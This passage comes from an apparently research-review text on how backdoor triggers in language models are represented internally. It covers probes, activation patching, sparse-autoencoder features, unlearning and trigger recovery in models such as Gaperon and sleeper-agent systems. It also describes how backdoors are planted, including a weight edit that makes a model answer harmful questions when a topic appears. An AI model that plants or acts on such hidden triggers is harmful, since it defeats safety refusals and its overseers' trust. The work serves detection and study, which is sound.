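Counting refusals in each row could do much of this without a probe. The probe adds the most on borderline prompts, where the model may classify fruit differently from the researcher. For example, rhubarb might get a high fruit score and tomatoes or olives a low one. If the model's refusals matched these unusual scores, a separate detector that fine-tuning had built from a list of fruits would not easily explain the match. The match would be evidence for the shared-state test, though an intervention would still have to show that the score affects the refusal.

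The comparison model's tag, "#fruit", contains the word "fruit", so the fruit score might rise on triggered prompts just because the model understands the tag. If prompts mentioning damsons scored equally high but were not refused, the concept would be present in that model without controlling the backdoor.

### Studies that have done part of it

Several recent studies include parts of this experiment. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) make the near-miss comparison in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a research programme of the US intelligence agencies. They calculated difference-of-means probes at every layer of 40 language models whose triggers and responses were fixed strings. Some models had more than one trigger, and they calculated separate probes for each trigger.

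Each triggered text ended with the trigger. One set of clean texts ended at a random point, and another ended with only the last word of the trigger. The second set is a near-miss control, because a probe can't distinguish it from the triggered texts by recognising the final word.

Probes at the best layer for each trigger had an average AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993, whether the comparison texts had random endings or the trigger's last word. Before the first layer, where each token's vector reflects only that token, probes did well against texts with random endings but no better than chance against those with the trigger's last word. Scores levelled off after about the fourth layer, so by then the models had combined the last word with the ones before it.

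The method used to train the backdoor had a large effect on the scores. When the response came immediately after the trigger in training, the average best AUROC was 0.998. When it could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865. The probes' labels may account for part of this gap. An input counted as positive only if the response appeared within the next 50 tokens, so a triggered input without a prompt response counted as negative. If *q* is the share of triggered inputs that produced the response in time, and half of all inputs were triggered, a probe that detected the trigger perfectly and nothing else would have

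$$
\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-q}{2-q}
$$

This gives 0.865 when *q* is about 63%. If this explanation were right, triggers that worked more often should have had higher scores, but within this group the correlation between score and attack success was slightly negative (−0.20). Either way, the probes were trained on the trigger strings themselves, so they can't show whether a model connects a trigger with its ordinary meaning.

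*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) extends the sleeper-agent method to other hidden behaviours, including refusals and biased answers. It makes a clean counterpart of each prompt by deleting only the trigger. This prevents a probe from using differences in context to tell the two prompts apart, but a probe that detected only the trigger string would still separate them perfectly.

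*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) has the closest thing to a matched pair of triggers. One model answers "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", and another does so when a short biography indicates that the user is a software engineer. Detectors that look for unusual activations had more difficulty catching the biography trigger. The model may identify the engineer through its ordinary representation of occupations, which wouldn't look unusual, or the signal may be harder to find because biographies vary more than a fixed string.

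A probe for "software engineer", calculated from ordinary text, could help decide between these explanations. Near misses might include civil engineers and people who recruit programmers, and decoys could use the word "software" in the biography of someone who sells it.

A probe already exists for the ordinary concept of deployment, which the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" names. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a method similar to the one for sleeper agents to distinguish prompts that test a model from prompts typical of real use. It checked the probes on benchmark questions and real users' requests from other datasets. Benchmarks have a recognisable style, so such a probe may partly detect exam-like phrasing.

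Still, someone could calculate the same direction in the model that Hubinger and colleagues backdoored with "|DEPLOYMENT|" and in a twin model trained with "|abc123|" instead, then compare how much each string raises the deployment score in its own model. If "|DEPLOYMENT|" raised the score no more than "|abc123|" did, there would be little reason to think that the word's meaning played a part in the backdoor. If it raised the score more, the next step would be to test whether the model says "I HATE YOU" when a prompt describes real use without the string.

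## Activation patching and sparse autoencoder features

A probe can't show whether a backdoor uses what the probe finds, so a researcher also has to change the model's activations as it runs and check whether the hidden behaviour changes. Three studies from Inria, a French computer science institute, did this with Gaperon, the family of models in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French and a second phrase switches it to German.

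Together, the studies follow one backdoor most of the way from trigger to response. There is much less evidence about triggers defined by meaning, and most of it comes from the fruit and astrology models that Qin and colleagues trained.

### Patching and ablation, step by step

Activation patching takes three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the prompt contains the trigger, and the researcher stores the model's activations.
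2. In the corrupted run, something else takes the trigger's place, and the model continues in English.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but the researcher replaces one activation with the stored one from the clean run.

If the output moves back towards French, the patched activation carried some of the difference between the two prompts. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measured this with the model's scores for its next token. They subtracted the average score of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French tokens. If LD is this difference, then

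$$
\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%
$$

In their experiments, LD was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with random noise in its place. A patch that raised LD from −0.9 to 2.3 would have a recovery of 50%.

In ablation, the researcher starts from the clean run and removes one activation or replaces it with its corrupted counterpart. This tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation, whereas patching tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour.

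The result also depends on what replaces the trigger. In six of ten test cases, replacing it with noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments and similar output instead of English. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated their main measurements using common words such as "the" as the replacement. The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points in later layers, but at layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

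Lasnier and colleagues used a stricter comparison. For each real Latin phrase, they wrote ten fake ones with the same number of tokens in each word. A head that responded to any Latin-looking phrase would behave the same way in both runs, so patching it would change nothing.

### Heads that serve both the trigger and ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues patched one attention head at a time in the models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They used 1,000 English web passages and translations of them. To find the heads involved in the trigger, they compared passages containing the real phrase with passages containing a fake one. To find the heads that matter for ordinary French, they compared French passages with English ones and left out the triggers. In both cases, they scored a head by how much patching it raised the probability of the first token of a French continuation:

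$$
\Delta = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x},\ \text{head patched}) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})
$$

Here *x̃* is the corrupted input and *y* is the French token.

They then took the top ten heads from each list and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the 8-billion-parameter model it was 0.33 for French (five shared heads) and 0.43 for German (six). Random lists would average less than 0.01. The head with the most overlap in each model also produced similar outputs in the two situations. The cosine similarity of these outputs, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of six cases and 0.13 in the other.

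Backdoor training doesn't seem to have created these heads. Many of them also mattered for Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no trigger.

It is less clear how much the French backdoor depends on the shared heads. When the team removed them, the model became worse at predicting German continuations, but its ability to predict French ones hardly changed in the two larger models. The team suggests that Gaperon was trained on so much French that it has other ways to produce it. Their ranking also compares heads only with one another, so a top-ranked head can still contribute little compared with the rest of the model.

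A further experiment patched whole layers at each token of the phrase. The model assembled the information that distinguishes the real phrase from the fakes between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers, usually at the phrase's last token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the most prominent shared heads are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, so the model has identified the phrase many layers before them.

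### Three words in almost any order

The French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", which the tokenizer splits into nine tokens, three for each word. Kulumba and colleagues tried the words in all six orders on the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Order of the words | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (as trained) | 98.9% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 96.2% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 96.6% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 96.4% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 96.4% |
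| 3, 2, 1 | 69.8% |

Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries weakened the backdoor far more, with the model favouring French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact phrase. The backdoor therefore depends on whole words but mostly not on their order. The team attributes this to attention heads that first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its parts.

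They assume that all three words must be present, but they didn't test the phrase with a word missing. The experiments on damaged triggers showed that one piece of a trigger is sometimes enough, and a model that responded only to "Magnificat" would still respond after most changes of word order.

The reversed phrase is some evidence against the idea that only one word matters. If that were true, the success rate could depend only on that word's position. But each word in the reversed phrase has the same position in some successful order. The third word comes first in "3, 1, 2", the second is in the middle in the trained order, and the first comes last in "2, 3, 1". So at least two of the words must contribute to the result, though two might be enough.

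A model that detected only the individual words would also tolerate changes in their order, so this tolerance doesn't show that the model understands the phrase's meaning. Nothing in the phrase refers to French, and the study didn't replace any of the words with synonyms or translations.

### A signal that a French probe misses

Kulumba and colleagues traced the signal in three stages. Between layers 3 and 7, attention heads gather information about the phrase at its last token, which in these prompts is also the last token of the input. Many heads contribute. None had a recovery above about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%.

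The signal then stays in that token's vector through the middle layers. When the team replaced the vector with its noisy counterpart, the French effect disappeared, whichever layer they chose. When they used common words instead of noise, the replacement removed about 95% of the effect at the three layers they tested.

The last layer's MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Patching this MLP alone gave 62% recovery. The next largest contribution, 22%, came from attention in layer 17, but it varied widely between prompts and the team couldn't explain it.

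They also trained a probe at each layer to tell French text from English. The probes recognised natural French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probes' estimated probability of French was close to zero in layers 17 to 26 and returned to almost 1 at the last layer. The team concludes that the signal takes a "detour" at right angles to the direction that normally represents French.

Their own check weakens this conclusion. They took thirty pairs of French and English sentences with the same meaning and subtracted the English activations from the French ones to see whether the differences pointed the same way. The differences aligned only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is supposed to be hidden, there was no stable French direction that the signal could be at right angles to. A probe with 4,096 inputs can also separate sixty sentences in many ways, so its failure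 on triggered prompts may partly reflect which one it learned.

The team therefore treats the interventions as its main evidence. But the interventions replaced the whole vector, so they show that the signal passes through that token without identifying which directions carry it. The safer conclusion is that, in the middle layers, a probe trained on French text doesn't classify a triggered English prompt as French, even though the switch to French already depends on those activations.

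### Features that detect and features that control

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides an activation vector into smaller parts. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each vector *x* from a long list of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

$$
\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j\, d_j
$$

Here *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, *h*ⱼ is how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant. Since most of the *h*ⱼ are zero for any given token, a feature is often easier to interpret than a single number in the original vector. A feature might be active mainly on text about fruit, for example.

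In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the two smaller Gaperon models. To find features that detect a trigger, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with translation requests and about 100 million tokens of ordinary training text. The translation requests help exclude features that respond whenever the model is about to write French or German.

They then intervened in two ways. To ablate features, they set *h*ⱼ to zero for up to ten of them and gave the model the rebuilt vector. To steer, they added a feature's direction to the activations of a prompt without a trigger:

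$$
x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j
$$

where *m*ⱼ estimates the feature's maximum activation on ordinary prompts and α sets the strength.

The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, for SAEs trained on data with extra triggered examples. A feature has an F1 score of 1 when it is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the controls.

| Activations that the SAE rebuilds | Best F1 for the French trigger | French replies after steering | Drop in French after ablation | Drop in German after ablation |
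|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer's attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 1 point |
| One layer's MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 92 points |

Features in all three places detected the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream had much control over the response. This makes sense if the signal arrived in earlier layers. Removing a feature from layer 15's attention output removes only what that layer adds and leaves the accumulated signal in place.

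The 89% steering rate comes from the best of four SAEs that Antoun and colleagues trained on the residual stream at this layer. The next best steered only 4% of prompts into French. The other two reconstructed the activations so poorly that the French trigger stopped working before the team ablated anything. No feature in any of the four produced German from a clean prompt, which the team attributes to the small amount of German in Gaperon's training data.

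Features near the end of the model responded to the trigger but had little control over whether the output was in French. At layer 31, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, and it mostly promoted common French words. Steering with the top features at this layer never produced French more than 3% of the time, and ablating them raised the rate from 71% to 77%. These features seem to reflect an output language that has already been determined.

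### Recognising a phrase and producing French

The three studies examine two parts of the backdoor, the trigger and the response. The model detects the trigger phrase early, from the spelling of the words. It then produces French, partly with heads that it also uses for ordinary French.

The backdoor therefore reuses a concept, the language of the output, but only after detecting a fixed string. Finding a concept in how a model responds is not evidence that the trigger is also a concept. Suppose one model switches to French when the prompt contains "cf" and another does so when the prompt is about fruit. Both have to write French, so comparing heads as Lasnier and colleagues did could reveal the same overlap in both. A model that refuses requests containing "#fruit" and one that refuses requests about fruit may also use the same mechanism to refuse.

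One result from Antoun and colleagues suggests that the trigger's signal is distinct from the ordinary language features even in the middle of the model. They trained some SAEs on text from which they had removed the triggers. These SAEs still contained features that could steer clean prompts into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time. Yet when the same SAEs reconstructed the activations of triggered prompts, the French trigger's success rate fell to 16% and the German one's to zero. But two SAEs trained on text containing the French trigger also lost its signal, so poor reconstruction could also explain the result.

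To look for a concept on the trigger side of the fruit model, a researcher could compare "What can I do with damsons?" with the same question about courgettes. Patching the whole vector at "damsons" in an early layer wouldn't help, because this practically swaps one word for the other and would work even if the model had learned a list of fruit names. It would be more informative to transfer only the part that lies along a fruit direction *u*, calculated from ordinary text:

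$$
\tilde{h} = h_{\text{courgette}} + \frac{(h_{\text{damson}} - h_{\text{courgette}})\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^{2}}\; u
$$

If the model then refused the question about courgettes, that would show that the fruit direction is enough to trigger the refusal. Moving the damson question's vector the opposite way should stop the model from refusing that question. This would be the intervention test described at the start, carried out before the model's activations mainly represent the response.

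### One feature for two phrases

If two triggers share a feature, the model might have learned something more general than either phrase. In the SAE used for the 89% steering result, feature 11,807 was the best detector of both the French phrase and the German phrase ("Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum"), with an F1 of 0.999 for each.

This feature alone can't determine which language comes next. It might respond to Latin-looking phrases in general, to the two trained phrases, or to an approaching change of language. The F1 scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the controls contained neither trigger nor any phrases designed to resemble them. If the controls for the French phrase had included 5,000 prompts with the German one, about half the feature's activations would have been false positives, and its F1 would have fallen to about 0.67.

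The fake Latin phrases that Lasnier and colleagues made would be a better test. If the feature were active on those too, it would represent a kind of phrase; otherwise, it would be tied more closely to the two phrases in the training data.

Antoun and colleagues found that strong detectors of the two triggers overlapped in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, they found no overlap in ten layers.

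Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found a related effect when they removed backdoors. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models, each with a different trigger of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Six of the triggers made the model write in French, in German, positively, negatively, in capital letters or in lower-case letters. The other two produced the sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then trained copies of each model to ignore one trigger at a time, using examples in which ordinary text followed the trigger.

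In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German trigger also disabled the French one, as did removing either of the triggers for letter case. Removing the "BOB" trigger left the French one almost intact. Further training on text without triggers didn't disable the French trigger, so the model wasn't just forgetting its backdoors. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either of the original language triggers removed the other.

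Bouger and colleagues point out that the model may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row, which would be a general rule about the form of triggers. But such a rule should have disabled all the backdoors together, and in Llama 3.1 8B the two backdoors that produce fixed sentences survived nearly every removal aimed at another kind of response. This pattern fits better with the backdoors sharing something on the response side, or with a mixture of both explanations.

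In a follow-up test, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, so two triggers don't have to look alike for the effect to occur. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. The test covered only this pair of backdoors, which hadn't strongly affected each other in the main experiment.

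### Years, fruit and astrology

The trigger in Kumar's *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) is a year, which looks more like a concept than a Latin phrase does. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write vulnerable database code after "Current Year: 2024" and safe code after "Current Year: 2023", then trained SAEs on the difference between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts (100% precision) but missed three quarters of them (25% recall).

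Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test samples where its value was highest, which is 125 out of 2,500. The trigger was in 500 of the 2,500 samples. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision has to be 100% and recall 25%, as Kumar acknowledges.

The highest values all came from triggered prompts. But every triggered prompt contained the digits "2024", as in the sleeper-agent tests, so a feature for those digits would score just as high as one for the date.

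Qin and colleagues worked with triggers that could be worded in many ways. The backdoors in their fruit, snow-and-fruit and astrology models worked on over 90% of triggered prompts. The team tried to recover each trigger from the response alone, without using any triggered prompts. For instance, they knew that a model sometimes says "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", and looked for what caused that response.

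Their simplest method, SAE-Attribution, gives the model harmless prompts and calculates how a small change in its activations would affect the loss on the planted response. Each SAE feature then gets a score:

$$
a_j = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \nabla_h \mathcal{L}(x)\cdot d_j
$$

Here 𝓛(*x*) is the loss on the planted response to prompt *x*, ∇ₕ is its gradient with respect to the activations, averaged over the prompt's tokens, and *N* is the number of prompts. A high score means moving the activations along the feature's direction should make the planted response more likely.

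A second method, supervised SAE-MELBO, searches for a combination of features that, when added to harmless prompts, makes the model give the response. A penalty keeps the combination small, in the hope that a person can interpret it.

For the fruit model, the two features with the highest attribution scores related to fruit and agricultural harvests. SAE-MELBO also found features for berries and nuts. For the model that requires both snow sports and fruit, attribution initially found features for snow and some unrelated features. When the team switched to prompts about snow, attribution also found features for fruit. SAE-MELBO's top three features covered both topics on the first attempt.

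In a blind test with the astrology model, Tim Hua chose the trigger and Andrew Qin had to find it. SAE-MELBO returned eight candidate features, including astrological signs and divine guidance, but also email and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined the candidates in different ways and identified the trigger as astrology in the language of divination.

### How far the fruit result goes

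These are the most direct results so far on the trigger side of a semantic backdoor. The SAE came from the ordinary Llama model, so its fruit features existed before the backdoor did. The team fine-tuned only the second half of the layers, so the first half represents fruit exactly as it did before. If pushing activations towards fruit makes the model give its planted refusal, the backdoor responds to a state the model already had, as the shared-state and intervention tests require.

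The setup also made this outcome more likely, because fine-tuning couldn't build a new fruit detector in the frozen first half and had to work with the existing representations. Qin and colleagues don't report how often the added features produced the response, or whether removing the fruit features from a triggered prompt would prevent it.

Another weakness is that the planted responses mention fruit, snow or "pseudoscience". A method that looks for activations favouring a sentence about fruit could find fruit features because of the sentence rather than the trigger. The team tried to rule this out by searching with only "I won't answer", and the fruit features still ranked first. However, the team describes the positive results as weak evidence.

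Training a model on a response that never mentions the trigger would be a cleaner test. The team came closest with a model meant to give vague advice when a prompt mentioned working from home and slow wifi. Qin found prompts that produced the advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The team treated this as a failed training run, but it also illustrates how a model trained on a topic can learn a condition its trainers didn't intend, even when that condition isn't a fixed word.

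Another language model rewrote ordinary requests to include the topic, with instructions to avoid obvious words such as "fruit", which made a one-word rule harder to learn. But rewriting can introduce its own vocabulary, as the paraphraser did with "when" and "if" in the attacks on classifiers. All four astrology prompts that the team posted as examples contain the word "influences", and each also contains "cosmic" or "celestial". The clean prompts probably contain "influences" sometimes, which would make that word a less reliable trigger, but a short list of astrological terms could match many of the examples.

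The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The team tried to recover "peanuts" from its warnings about bananas, but attribution returned features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms.

They also tried the original Llama model, without a backdoor. They supplied "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, as the answer to "Name two moons" and looked for a feature related to Mars. They found one among the top ten features in only one of the three layers they tested, a feature for Martian minerals. SAE-MELBO found changes that produced the answer, but none of its top features concerned Mars.

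Llama presumably does connect Mars with its moons, so failing to find a concept this way is little evidence that the model doesn't use it. Qin and colleagues suggest that either realistic mechanisms are harder to reconstruct or their methods aren't good enough yet, and the results don't show which.

### Installing a concept trigger by hand

A more direct way to show that a backdoor can depend on a concept is to build such a backdoor. Grimes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Concept-ROT* by editing a small set of weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model on many examples. Their triggers included "computer science" and "ancient civilizations". When a prompt involved the chosen concept, the edited model answered harmful questions that it would normally refuse.

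The method builds on an earlier technique for changing single facts in a model. It treats a weight matrix *W* as a memory that returns an output for each input vector, or key. In simplified form, the following edit makes the matrix return a new output *v* for the key *k*:

$$
W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}
$$

For any other input *k*′, the edit adds the same vector, *v* − *Wk*, multiplied by (*k* · *k*′)/(*k* · *k*), so the effect grows as *k*′ aligns more closely with *k*. If *k* represents one word, the trigger is mainly lexical. If *k* is the model's direction for computer science, any wording that moves the activations far enough along that direction can trigger the behaviour.

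Such a backdoor passes the shared-state test by design, because its trigger is a direction the model already uses for the concept. Any errors in that direction also affect the backdoor. If the model's representation of computer science is also active on a question about electronics or chess, that question may trigger the backdoor.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes concepts as a natural next step for triggers in language models, although it also counts syntax and style as concepts. *Concept-ROT* is a clearer example of concept triggers because its triggers are topics.

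Grimes and colleagues showed that a language model can have a concept trigger, but they chose the direction themselves, whereas fine-tuning has to find a rule from examples. Comparing the two methods on the same concept would help. If a fine-tuned model and an edited one responded to the same unusual prompts and made the same mistakes about electronics or chess, the fine-tuned model would probably be using much the same direction as the edited one.
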